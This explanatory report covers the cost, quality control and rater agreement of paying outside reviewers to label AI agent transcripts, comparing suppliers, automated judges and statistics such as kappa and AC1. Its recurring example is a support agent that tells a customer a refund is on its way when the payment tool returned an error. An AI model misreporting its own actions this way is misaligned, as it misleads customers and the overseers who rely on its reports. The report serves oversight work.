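# Paying outside reviewers to label AI conversations: cost, quality control and agreement with in-house judgement

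## What are outside reviewers hired to do?

Outside reviewers are people from another firm who are paid to read a share of an AI agent's conversations and record what went right or wrong. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, often by calling software tools while it talks with a user. Companies use agents to answer customers, process claims and write code. Some hire outside reviewers because a busy agent soon holds more conversations than their own staff could read. Each verdict a reviewer records is called a label, which can be a pass or fail, a score, or the name of an error.

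The cheaper check is an automated judge, a language model that labels conversations according to written criteria. It can label every conversation an agent has, but its errors go unnoticed until someone reads the same conversations and disagrees with its labels. This is a large part of why outside reviewers are hired.

Suppose a company has a support agent that handles 100,000 conversations a month. An automated judge checks all of them and flags 12,000 (12%) as failures. The company can't tell from the judge's output alone whether 12% is the agent's real failure rate, so it sends a random sample of 400 conversations to human reviewers.

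### The path of one transcript

Suppose one of the 400 conversations is about a broken kettle. The customer asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order, calls the payment system and tells the customer that the money is on its way. But the payment system had returned an error, and the refund did not go through.

A person who saw only the chat would find nothing wrong with it. The failure shows up in the transcript, the full record of the conversation with its tool calls and their results. Monitoring software, such as Datadog's, collects these records while the agent runs. *Annotation Queues*, the manual for Datadog's human-review feature, covers most of the steps between recording a conversation and labelling it. Reviewers see the user's inputs, the agent's outputs, the tool calls and the intermediate reasoning steps on one side of the screen, and a form for the label on the other. Datadog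 warns that a preview can contain truncated text, which in the kettle case might cut off the line that shows the failure.

The next step is to choose which conversations to review. Datadog's users can pick them by hand or write a rule that filters incoming traffic and sends a percentage of the matches to a review queue. The filter is the easiest place to introduce error into a measurement. A team hunting for bugs will sensibly filter for conversations that the judge has already failed, but it will then learn only about those 12,000 and miss any failures among the other 88,000. The kettle conversation may well be one of the missed failures, because the agent's reply reads so nicely. A random sample from all 100,000 can include conversations that the judge passed as well as those it failed.

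Software limits also affect the sample. Datadog's rules sample at most 5% of matching traffic and pause when a queue holds 1,000 records. If each conversation makes one record, a rule that samples 5% of all conversations would fill the queue after about 20,000 conversations. That would happen in the first week of the month, so the sample would cover only that week.

Before a transcript leaves the company, someone has to remove the customer's personal details. Names, addresses and card digits appear in the chat and again in the tool results. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, used to offer an anonymous crowd of workers for labelling. According to AWS's *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce*, a labelling job failed unless the buyer declared the data free of personally identifiable information. Buyers who could not declare this had to use their own staff or a specialist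 vendor. The declaration was a setting in the job request, so buyers had to remove the information themselves.

Removing too much information can also hide evidence that reviewers need. If someone blanks out every order number, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the right order. Replacing each number with its own stand-in, used in both the chat and the tool call, keeps that evidence.

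The reviewer receives the cleaned transcript and a rubric, the written criteria for giving a label. For the kettle, the rubric might include "Fail the conversation if the agent reports an action that it did not complete." Datadog lets the buyer define each label as a yes or no, a category, a number or free text, and add a pass/fail mark and a space for the reviewer's reasoning. The sample categories in its manual are hallucination (the model made something up), formatting error and refusal. None of them quite fits the kettle, so the company would have to add its own, such as "false report of an action". Buyers who start from a stock list usually find a few such gaps once people begin reading the transcripts.

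Often more than one person labels the same transcript. AWS advised its customers to set the number by the difficulty of the job, because extra people can improve labels on complex work but may make no difference on simple work. Agreement is how often two raters give the same label. Analysts report it either raw or as kappa, which corrects for chance so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. When raters differ, someone, usually a more senior person, has to decide the final label, which is called adjudication. Datadog's software marks the labels on which reviewers disagree and suggests a final value. For a yes-or-no label it suggests the most common answer, or nothing if there is a tie. A person with authority over the queue must accept, reject or edit any suggestion before it counts.

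The buyer also needs a way to judge how good the reviewers are. The reference point is the label the buyer's own staff give, called the in-house label, because only the buyer can say what it means by a good conversation. Reviewers may start with a training round, in which they all label the same transcripts and discuss their differences before paid work begins. Later, the supplier can slip in gold items, which are transcripts with a correct label settled in advance, and the buyer's staff can relabel an audit sample without seeing the reviewers' labels.

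Datadog can then pair the reviewer's label with the automated judge's and show whether they agree. In the kettle example, the judge gave a pass and the reviewer gave a fail. However, the standard review screen also shows the automated evaluation results, and a reviewer who has just read "pass" is no longer giving an independent second opinion. A buyer who wants an independent opinion needs a screen that leaves out the verdict, and Datadog lets customers build their own screens.

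Of the 400 random transcripts, the judge will have flagged roughly 48 and passed roughly 352. Reviewers can find its false alarms among the 48 and its misses, like the kettle, among the 352, so sending them only the flagged transcripts would save money but leave the misses undetected.

A judge's sensitivity is the share of true failures that it catches, and its specificity is the share of true passes that it lets through. These two rates and the base rate, the share of all transcripts that are true failures, determine how many conversations the judge flags. Very different agents can produce the same count. The judge would flag 12,000 conversations if 15,000 were failures and it caught 12,000 of them with no false alarms. It would also flag 12,000 if only 4,000 were failures and it caught them all but also flagged 8,000 good conversations. Human labels make it possible to distinguish these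 cases and, with some arithmetic, correct the 12% figure.

### Measuring, calibrating and training

The company divides the number of failures among its 400 labels by 400 to estimate the agent's failure rate without relying on the automated judge. It also uses the labels to calibrate a metric, which means using human labels to measure and correct an automated judge's errors, so that the judge's verdicts on the other 99,600 conversations become usable.

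People also buy labels to train models, and much of the labelling trade grew up around that. AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth* assumes that training needs a large labelled dataset, and it describes an option in which machine learning decides which items people need to label. This can be a reasonable way to save effort when training a model, but it would be a mistake when estimating a failure rate, at least without a correction, because people would no longer be labelling a random sample. A company that has trained its agent or its judge on a set of labelled transcripts also can no longer use those transcripts to test it fairly.

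The uses can look much alike to a reviewer. In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal that appears to be a translation, an out-of-work content marketer under the pseudonym Katya describes two jobs from the same supplier, Mercor. In the first, she and several hundred others spent hours on each task, writing questions for a chatbot, then ideal answers, then long lists of criteria for what made an answer ideal. This was plainly training material. In the second, she rated a chatbot's conversations with real users, many of them apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English, on how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right. Such ratings could be used to train a model or to measure one, and the task doesn't show which. On the first job, at least, the managers called the buyer only "the client". This is one worker's account,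 but it suggests that a buyer can't count on reviewers to know what their labels are for unless somebody tells them.

### Three kinds of supplier

On an open crowd marketplace, a buyer posts small tasks and registered workers do them for a fee. The best known was Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005. Amazon advertised a "global, on-demand, 24/7 workforce", and AWS said it had more than 500,000 independent contractors. The buyer chose the price per task, the time limit and how many people worked on each item. Mechanical Turk offered speed and a large workforce, but it was never an easy fit for support transcripts full of company policy, because the workers had no particular reason to know the policy and the buyer could not send them confidential material.

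A more recent weakness of crowdwork is that the workers may use language models themselves. *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (The Decoder, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which many did. A company that hired such workers to check an automated judge would be paying for the output of another model.

A managed team is a group of reviewers whom the supplier recruits, trains and supervises for a client. Concentrix, an outsourcing company, sells such teams through AWS's online marketplace. It lists evaluation of language models, multilingual review, audit sampling and error analysis, and for sensitive work it offers secure sites and teams with controlled access. It also lists "calibration", which in this trade usually means getting reviewers to apply a rubric in the same way. A buyer who wants an automated judge corrected may understand the word differently,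 so its meaning is worth checking before signing. Concentrix prices the work by quote.

The listing is good evidence of what Concentrix offers, but not that the labels are accurate. AWS says in a disclaimer beneath it that it does not vouch for vendors' descriptions. The same caution applies to every supplier's page, however specific it is.

The third kind is the network of professionals, a large roster of experts in various fields whom the supplier matches to projects. A prominent example is Mercor, which began as a recruitment platform. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by its co-founder Foody (2026), puts the network at more than five million experts. According to 凤凰网, Mercor has said that about 30,000 people work on its platform in a given week, well under 1% of that total. The first figure counts everyone on the roster, so the second is more useful to a buyer who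 wants to know how many reviewers are actually available. These networks promise judgement in fields where an untrained reader could not tell a good answer from a bad one. A contract-review agent may need that expertise, though an agent handling a refund for a kettle probably doesn't.

### Amazon leaves and Mercor moves in

Until the middle of 2026, a company could hire both crowds and managed teams through Amazon. Mechanical Turk supplied the crowd, and software called Ground Truth sent labelling tasks to the crowd, to an outside vendor or to the customer's own staff. Ground Truth Plus was the managed version. AWS said that Amazon's experts picked the workforce for each project from Amazon's own employees or approved vendors.

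Amazon shut down most of this within three months. Classmethod's *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions* (2026) reproduces the lists that AWS published on 30 June. Ground Truth Plus ended that day, and Ground Truth and Mechanical Turk were to stop taking new customers on 30 July. At that point, Amazon told existing users in a notice on the Mechanical Turk site that the change would not affect them. In late August, it put up a banner announcing that the marketplace would close altogether, and it followed with an email on 27 August. According to Tech Policy Press' *Mechanical Turk is closing* (2026), this gave workers in more than 200 countries about a month's notice.

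Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) confirms that the marketplace closed permanently on 30 September. The closure also removed the crowd option from Ground Truth. Existing customers can still use Ground Truth with a vendor or their own staff, but new customers cannot sign up.

Amazon gave no reason for closing Mechanical Turk beyond "an assessment". TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* interprets the closure as a sign that the business around human data work has changed, with AI handling more of the simple tasks and specialised companies increasingly packaging the remaining human work for training and evaluation. That fits the rest of the market, but it is an outsider's interpretation. Mechanical Turk's customers included insurance and travel companies, which were still using its workers for data work in August and had to find an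 alternative.

Specialised firms want customers beyond the AI laboratories. On 10 November 2026 Mercor announced a $750 million funding round at a $20 billion valuation and said it would offer companies across the economy the evaluation work it had been doing for the laboratories. New customers will find it hard to match the spending of the laboratories, which have bought most of Mercor's work so far, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). The article also reports Foody's statement that annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June. Part of the $750 million went to buying employees' shares, and Mercor has not said how much is left for the expansion.

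Mercor justifies the move by arguing that a model can do well on a public benchmark and still fail on one company's own systems, policies and odd cases. This is hard to dispute, and the kettle is a small example. But the product Mercor describes is a custom benchmark, a test built from the company's workflows to compare models. It would measure how a model handles prepared tasks, whereas the 400 transcripts record what the agent did with real customers last month, including the ones it told that their money was coming. Mercor's experts could presumably read those transcripts too, but Foody does not mention such a service, and the announcement includes no prices.

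## What does an outside label cost?

Suppliers that publish their prices mostly charge by the hour, but a buyer needs to know the price of a label. That depends on how long a transcript takes to read, how many people read it, and how much of the work the buyer's own staff check afterwards. Some labels also have to be redone, and someone has to write the rubric and train the reviewers before any of this starts. Put together:

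Outside reviewing = transcripts × reviewers per transcript × hours per transcript × hourly price × (1 + share redone at the buyer's expense)

In-house checking = transcripts checked × hours per transcript × hourly cost of staff

Cost per usable label = (set-up + outside reviewing + in-house checking) ÷ transcripts that end up with a label the buyer accepts

In-house checking includes both auditing and any adjudication that falls to the buyer's staff.

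This estimate assumes that each of the 400 support transcripts takes 12 minutes to read, three reviewers label each one, the supplier charges $25 an hour, and an hour of staff time costs the company $100. Reading all 400 once takes 80 hours, so three readings take 240 hours and cost $6,000. Staff then audit 100 transcripts, which takes 20 hours and costs $2,000. The total before set-up and rework is $8,000, or $20 per transcript.

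The staff could instead label all 400 themselves, once each. That would take 80 hours and also cost $8,000, so outsourcing saves no money in this example. It does save 60 hours of staff time, which may matter more if the only people who know the refund policy well have other jobs.

For $8,000, the company can get three outside opinions on every transcript and a check on a quarter of them. The same money buys one in-house opinion per transcript, from the people whose judgement defines a good conversation.

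### When outsourcing saves money

If staff audit a quarter of the transcripts, outsourcing is cheaper only when the reviewers' combined hourly price is less than three-quarters of the hourly cost of staff. The tie comes from the round numbers, since three reviewers at $25 cost $75 an hour, exactly three-quarters of the $100 for staff. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time, leaves out set-up costs and keeps the audit at 100 transcripts.

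| Change to the example | Outside reviewing | Audit | Total | Staff label everything once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| One reviewer per transcript | $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Five reviewers per transcript | $10,000 | $2,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| Three reviewers at $6 an hour | $1,440 | $2,000 | $3,440 | $8,000 |
| One expert at $135 an hour | $10,800 | $2,000 | $12,800 | $8,000 |
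| Only 100 transcripts | $1,500 | $2,000 | $3,500 | $2,000 |
| 2,000 transcripts | $30,000 | $2,000 | $32,000 | $40,000 |

In the row for 100 transcripts, staff would relabel everything the company had paid the supplier to label. That makes little sense as a way to buy labels, but a company may still want a small pilot like this to find out whether the supplier is any good.

Set-up costs make the first batch more expensive. Suppose staff spend 24 hours, costing $2,400, expanding the rubric so that outsiders can use it and running a training round. Paying six outside reviewers for four hours of training each adds $600. Staff labelling their own transcripts could use a rougher rubric, so this example counts the full $3,000 as an extra cost of using outsiders. With set-up included, the first 400 labels cost $27.50 each, and the saving in staff time falls from 60 hours to 36.

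A bigger batch lowers the set-up cost per transcript. The audit doesn't have to grow with the batch, because its precision depends mainly on how many transcripts staff check rather than on their share of the batch. Three outside reviewers cost $15 per transcript and one member of staff costs $20. At a saving of $5 per transcript, it takes 1,000 transcripts to cover the cost of the set-up and the audit.

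The result is different if the company buys the 4,800 labels in monthly batches of 400 over a year. If staff audit 100 transcripts each month, the two routes cost the same every month and the company never recovers the $3,000 set-up cost. To recover it, the company would have to audit less once it had some reason to trust the reviewers. At 50 audited transcripts a month, it would save $1,000 a month and recover the $3,000 in three months.

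The number of reviewers is usually easier to change. If the label is pass or fail and the majority decides, a third reviewer can't change the result when the first two agree, so the buyer needs a third opinion only when they differ. If they differ on 15% of transcripts, the job takes 860 readings instead of 1,200 and costs $4,300 instead of $6,000, with the same final labels. Using a single reviewer saves more but loses some accuracy, and the buyer can no longer use disagreements to spot an unclear rubric.

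The cost of rework is harder to predict. Paying to have a tenth of the reviewing redone would add $600. A supplier may offer to redo poor work for free, but the buyer's staff still have to check the new work, and a second audit of 100 transcripts costs another $2,000.

### Minutes per transcript

The 12 minutes is an assumption and may be too low. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three experienced data scientists checked the criticisms that AI judges had made of AI agents. This took about 20 minutes per conversation on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-support tasks, and about 30 minutes per run on a data-science coding test.

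These people were doing a different job from the one in the example. For each step that a judge had flagged, they decided whether there was an error and whether the judge had explained it correctly. They didn't have to search unflagged conversations for errors, which Pisupati and colleagues consider more cumbersome, but one conversation could contain several flags, and each needed its own verdict. A plain pass or fail might take more or less time, but the figure is reason enough not to sign a contract based on a guess.

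At 20 minutes per transcript, outside review with an audit and labelling everything in-house would each cost about $13,300. Longer transcripts raise both costs in proportion, so they don't change which option is cheaper, but a difference in speed between outside and in-house reviewers does. Outsiders who have to keep looking up the refund policy might need 15 minutes where staff need 12, which would raise the outside total to $9,500 while the in-house total stayed at $8,000.

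Longer agent tasks cost much more to label. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, at $20 an hour, relabelling existing agent transcripts would cost $9.20 each for Who&When, which identifies the agent and step that caused a failure, and $38 each for TRAIL, where labelling and checking take 115 person-minutes. For *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people labelled every step of an agent's work on a computer, often over hundreds of steps. A single annotator needed 5 to 20 hours per task. At $25 an hour, having one person label one task would cost $125 to $500.

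Much of the difference comes from what the buyer asks for. Judging every step takes far longer than judging the whole conversation, and a company that only wants a failure rate doesn't need step-by-step verdicts. It could ask reviewers to name and locate the error only in transcripts that fail.

The best way to find out how long a review takes is to run a trial. In *Human Review Services by iMerit* on AWS Marketplace, the labelling company iMerit recommends a sample batch to settle instructions, difficult cases and approximate task times before a full order. At the prices in the example, twenty transcripts with three reviewers each would cost $300 if each review took the assumed 12 minutes.

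### Published prices and an accuracy promise

Pripton, another supplier, charges $25 an hour for reviewers based in the United States, according to AWS Marketplace's *Human Review Services by Pripton*. These trained reviewers score AI outputs against an agreed rubric and record their reasons. Pripton sets no minimum order and offers no volume discount.

Pripton also sells an English-language service for $5 an hour on AWS Marketplace, without the promise of American reviewers. Objectways, whose reviewers work in India, charges $6 an hour in AWS Marketplace's *Human Review Services by Objectways Technologies*, and iMerit, with shifts in India, Bhutan and the United States, charges $6.48.

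At these prices, three readings of all 400 transcripts cost between $1,200 and about $1,560. The $2,000 audit is then the largest expense, and negotiating another dollar off the hourly rate would save at most $240. It would be better to check whether the labels are right. The listings offer limited help with this. iMerit's examples are mostly of outlining objects in images and extracting data from documents, and its listing gives the refund policy as "None".

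Pripton promises to redo a delivered project at no extra cost if its accuracy falls below 96.5%, and it makes the same promise at $5 an hour as at $25. It doesn't state on either listing what the labels have to match to count as accurate. The standard could be gold items that Pripton has prepared, the verdicts of its own senior reviewers, or the buyer's in-house labels. A supplier could score well on either of the first two while misreading the buyer's policy on every difficult case.

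Even with a clear reference, a single accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter most. A promise of 96.5% accuracy allows 14 wrong labels in a batch of 400. If only 12 of those conversations are failures, a reviewer could pass all 400 without reading them, miss every failure, and still score 97%. A buyer should therefore ask for a separate figure for the share of true failures caught.

The contract also needs to set how many labels are checked. Even if a supplier's true accuracy were exactly 96.5%, a random audit of 100 labels would find five or more errors about a quarter of the time, and the two sides could easily disagree about whether poor work or chance was the cause. The rework terms also need to be in writing. An "AI Insights" box on the $25 listing leaves it unclear whether rework adds billable hours, although Pripton promises in its refund policy on the same page that it doesn't.

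Amazon also lists a much lower price. When AWS launched model evaluation on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, in 2024, it charged $0.21 for each task completed by the customer's own reviewers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock model evaluation is now generally available* defines a task as one worker submitting an evaluation of one prompt and its responses. AWS's price page, *Amazon Bedrock*, still listed that fee in August 2026.

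That fee is for software. The customer supplies the reviewers and pays separately for their time and for running the model under test. If AWS counted each transcript as one task, the fee for 400 would be $84, compared with $8,000 for staff time. Augmented AI, Amazon's service for sending a model's outputs to people for review, has a similar arrangement. AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI* explains that AWS charges a fee for each item reviewed and an outside vendor sets its own price on top. A surprisingly low quote per label may therefore exclude the reviewers' pay.

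### Experts and the supplier's share

Work that needs a professional usually costs more than $25 an hour. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, a job board for this kind of work, covers the rates that platforms advertised to workers from 7 November to 4 December 2026. The median for mathematics and science jobs open to US residents was $90 an hour. The table shows how much rates differ between platforms within one field, wherever they hire.

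| Field | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) | 15 |
| Law | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) | 18 |

Platforms hiring in different countries accounts for only part of the spread. Even among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. "A lawyer" is too vague a specification to price, because it could mean a recent graduate or a partner with twenty years' experience in one area of tax law.

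Some job advertisements offer more than these medians. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, gives a top rate of $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. These jobs are for training models, and a company checking an agent may not need people as highly qualified.

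At the other end, *TRACER* (2026), a study of simulated users, paid trained annotators 50 RMB an hour, or about $7, and had a dedicated reviewer check their work. Pripton's $5 has to cover management and profit as well as the reviewer's wages, so its reviewers presumably earn less than that.

The rates on the job board are what workers receive. The buyer pays more, and the accounts of Mercor, the expert network now seeking business from ordinary companies, give an idea of how much more. *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, an article in The Information based on financial documents, reports that Mercor took in $614 million of gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025. Two years earlier, the figure was $10 million. About 91% of the 2026 revenue came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models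 on which other products are built, and roughly $55 million came from all other customers.

Gross revenue here means everything customers pay, including the money passed on to the experts, as SiliconANGLE (2025) explained for Mercor's earlier figures. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's report, states that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. It puts Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, at about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

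These figures are second-hand, and 茄子 makes at least one error, describing the 70% rise as year-over-year growth. But the contractor share is plausible, since Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, puts it at 60–70%.

If two-thirds of the price reaches the expert, the buyer pays about one and a half times the advertised rate. An expert paid $90 an hour would cost the buyer about $135, the figure in the earlier table. With one expert per transcript and a quarter of the work audited, outsourcing would break even only if the company's own staff cost $180 an hour. This estimate uses Mercor's average across all its work, and any single contract could be quite different.

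Mercor still has to pay for its own employees, recruiting and software out of the remaining third, so not all of it is profit. That share is not unusually large. Innodata, a listed company that supplies AI data, reported an adjusted gross margin of 49% on its second-quarter earnings call (Innodata, 2026). "Adjusted" means that Innodata leaves out some costs, so the two margins aren't strictly comparable.

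茄子 reports that Mercor expects its margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If expert pay stayed at $90 an hour, a 46% margin would mean a price of about $167 an hour. Mercor attributes the expected rise to scale and a change in its mix of business, so it might reach those margins by selling more software rather than by charging more for people's time. A buyer negotiating a multi-year contract should still ask whether Mercor expects to raise its hourly prices.

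### What an automated judge costs

Language model providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is usually a short word or part of one. According to AWS, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 has cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written on Bedrock since the end of August 2026. If a support transcript and its rubric come to 8,000 tokens and the model writes 500 in reply, each verdict costs just over 3 cents. Judging the 400 sampled conversations this way would cost about $13, while three outside reviewers would cost $6,000, nearly 500 times as much.

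Research papers give figures of the same order for judges:

- *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026), which scored an AI system's answers in company support cases, puts the cost at about 1.4 cents per turn of the conversation, or $6.60 for 469 turns.
- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports between $0.37 and $4.11 per 1,000 rubric judgements for language models, on material such as exam answers and short dialogues. A specialised model that returns only a decision cost about a cent per 1,000. The paper's subtitle calls the cheaper judges "Wrong in the Same Places".

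Using several models at once doesn't close the gap. According to *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a panel of judges that debate a verdict costs two or three times as much as a single judge, or somewhat more. That would still be about ten cents per transcript.

Few studies directly compare people and machines on the same agent transcripts. An early one, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge and colleagues, 2024), had three people judge AI-written software for 55 tasks. They spent 86.5 hours in total, which came to $1,297.50 at $15 an hour. An AI agent judged the same work for $30.58, so the people cost about 42 times as much.

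*OSWorld-Pro* provides a newer and larger comparison. The human labelling took more than 5,000 hours for 305 tasks, partly because a second person labelled each task independently before giving feedback on the first person's work. Wang and colleagues don't give the price, but at $25 an hour it would exceed $125,000, or about $410 per task. Running the best automated judge on all 305 tasks cost $249.60, or 82 cents each. The ratio of human to automated cost is again about 500 to 1. The difference from 2024 isn't evidence of a trend, since the tasks and the assumed wages both differ.

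The cheap labels were better on some questions than others. Wang and colleagues scored the judge against the human labels, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The judge scored 94.3 on whether a step had completed part of the task, close to the 97.6 that people scored, but only 61.9 on whether that part was feasible, where people scored 91.6. Spending more didn't fix this. The same model scored 67.5 on feasibility with its reasoning switched off, at about $189 for the whole set, and did worse at the most expensive setting.

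Cheap verdicts also become expensive when a company judges every conversation. At about 3 cents each, judging all 100,000 conversations costs about $3,150 a month. If the judge checked every turn at 1.4 cents, with an average of ten turns per conversation, the monthly bill would be $14,000, more than the human labels cost in the first month, including set-up.

The company in the example needs both human labels and the judge's labels. The human labels cost $8,000, which is part of the cost of running the judge. Spread over the 100,000 conversations whose score they help to correct, that is eight cents a conversation.

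### Paying by the hour or by the task

Hourly and per-transcript contracts can have the same expected price but reward different behaviour. If a transcript takes 12 minutes to review, $25 an hour works out to $5 per transcript. But a reviewer paid $5 per transcript who finishes each one in four minutes makes $75 an hour, if the whole fee reaches the reviewer. The easiest way to work that fast is to read the chat and skip the tool results. In the kettle conversation, the chat looks fine and the error is in the payment system's reply, so a reviewer who skipped the tool results would pass the conversation and still earn the full fee.

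Paying by the task also discourages reviewers from taking long transcripts. If they can choose their work, they will leave long conversations, such as a forty-turn argument about a missing parcel, until last or skip them. The conversations they avoid are probably not a random sample. A buyer can reduce the problem by paying more for longer transcripts, or by assigning transcripts at random and requiring a label for each.

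Hourly pay removes the reward for skimming, but it gives the supplier and its reviewers no reason to work quickly. If reviewers take 18 minutes per transcript instead of 12, the outside bill rises from $6,000 to $9,000. The buyer can't easily tell whether they were careful or slow, and the supplier earns more either way. To estimate the total cost, the buyer therefore needs an expected time per transcript as well as an hourly rate.

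Objectways and iMerit bill in ten-second steps, so a short task isn't rounded up to a full hour. Objectways charges only for active review time, according to its AWS Marketplace listing. It is unclear whether that includes time spent rereading the rubric or discussing a hard case. If no one pays for that time, reviewers have a reason to skip the work, so the contract should state who pays for it.

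Mercor charges a flat percentage fee, according to SiliconANGLE. It therefore earns more per hour from an expensive expert than from a cheap one, so a buyer shouldn't let the supplier decide how senior a reviewer the work needs.

The buyer's contract also doesn't determine how the supplier pays its reviewers. A supplier can charge by the hour but pay by the task, so the buyer bears the risk of slow work while the reviewers still have a reason to rush. Buyers can ask about this and request the time spent on each transcript. Wang and colleagues used annotation times, along with repeated patterns in the answers, to check that annotators weren't handing the work to a language model. Buyers could use the same records to spot rushed work, such as a 40-turn conversation reviewed in 90 seconds.

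## How is agreement between reviewers measured, and what does it show?

Annotation times can reveal a reviewer who rushes, but not one who reads slowly and misunderstands the rubric. To check for misunderstandings, a buyer can have two people label the same transcripts independently and compare the labels.

Suppose two reviewers each give a pass or a fail to all 400 support transcripts:

| | B fails | B passes | Total |
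|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| A passes | 20 | 340 | 360 |
| Total | 40 | 360 | 400 |

The labels match on 360 of the 400 transcripts, so raw agreement is 90%, but 340 of those matches are passes. Of the 40 transcripts that reviewer A failed, reviewer B failed only 20. The 40 disputed transcripts matter a great deal to a company that wants to know its agent's failure rate, which would be 5% if a senior reviewer passed them all and 15% if the reviewer failed them all.

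### Four measures

Raw agreement is good enough for a quick check during a training round, or when passes and failures are about equally common. When one label is much more common, two people will often match by luck. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

Kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the reviewers would match if each failed the same share of transcripts as before but chose which ones at random. Here each fails 10%, so they would both fail 1% of transcripts and both pass 81%, for a chance agreement of 82%. Their actual agreement of 90% is 8 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 18, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

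Cohen's kappa suits two reviewers who both label every transcript. For three or more, researchers often use a relative of it called Fleiss' kappa.

A supplier's records are often messier than that, with a pool of reviewers who each see some of the transcripts. Krippendorff's alpha was made for such data. It allows any number of reviewers, missing labels and several kinds of scale, as Krippendorff (2011) explains in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*. On a scale of 1 to 5, for instance, it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. The general formula is:

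Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

With two reviewers and a pass-or-fail label, this becomes:

Alpha = 1 − (number of labels − 1) × disputed transcripts ÷ (fail labels × pass labels)

Of the example's 800 labels, 80 are fails and 720 are passes, so alpha is 1 − 799 × 40 ÷ (80 × 720), or 0.45. That is almost the same as kappa.

Alpha can be calculated when some labels are missing, but the result can mislead a buyer who pays for a third opinion only when the first two differ. If the third reviewer failed 20 of the 40 disputed transcripts and passed the other 20, alpha would rise from 0.45 to 0.55, although the first two reviewers agreed no better than before. It is safer to calculate agreement from the first two labels alone.

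The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 for data in which one label is far more common than the other. It uses the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of chance, which *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives for any number of categories. For a pass-or-fail label it is:

Chance agreement = 2 × share of labels that are fails × share that are passes

In the example, Gwet's estimate of chance agreement is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18), or 0.88. The estimate can never exceed 50%, so AC1 stays high when failures are rare.

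### The effect of the base rate

A supplier could therefore report either 0.44 or 0.88 for the same work. In the table, raw agreement stays at 90% while the number of transcripts each reviewer marks as failing changes.

| Case | Both fail | Only one fails | Both pass | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 20 | 40 | 340 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Failures are half of all cases | 180 | 40 | 180 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
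| A fails 40, B passes everything unread | 0 | 40 | 360 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

When failures make up half of all cases, chance agreement drops from 82% to 50%, and the same 90% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.80. In the last row, B has done no work, yet AC1 is slightly higher than it was for two people who read the transcripts. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a similar case, where two observers agreed on only one of the two labels, and AC1 stayed very close to raw agreement while kappa was negative. A buyer who is paying people to find failures shouldn't accept AC1 on its own.

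The low kappa in the example is informative, because the reviewers disagree about which conversations failed. Statisticians call a low kappa beside high raw agreement the "kappa paradox", and many treat it as a defect. Kappa does change with the base rate of failures, even when the reviewers' skill stays the same. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of true failures and pass 95% of good conversations, and their mistakes are unrelated. If half the conversations are failures, their kappa will be about 0.72. If 5% are failures, it will be about 0.41, even though raw agreement rises from 86% to 90%. If a contract required a kappa of 0.7, the supplier could miss it because the agent improved and failures became rarer, even though the reviewers were as accurate as before.

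*Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023) compared two sets of human labels for 1,634 chatbot replies. The annotators agreed on whether the chatbot had shown empathy in 77.1% of replies, and on whether it had contradicted itself in 93.1%. But the published figures imply a lower kappa for self-contradiction (about 0.41) than for empathy (about 0.51). Annotators marked self-contradiction in just 6% of replies, compared with 38% for empathy, and when one of them marked a self-contradiction, the other did so less than half the time.

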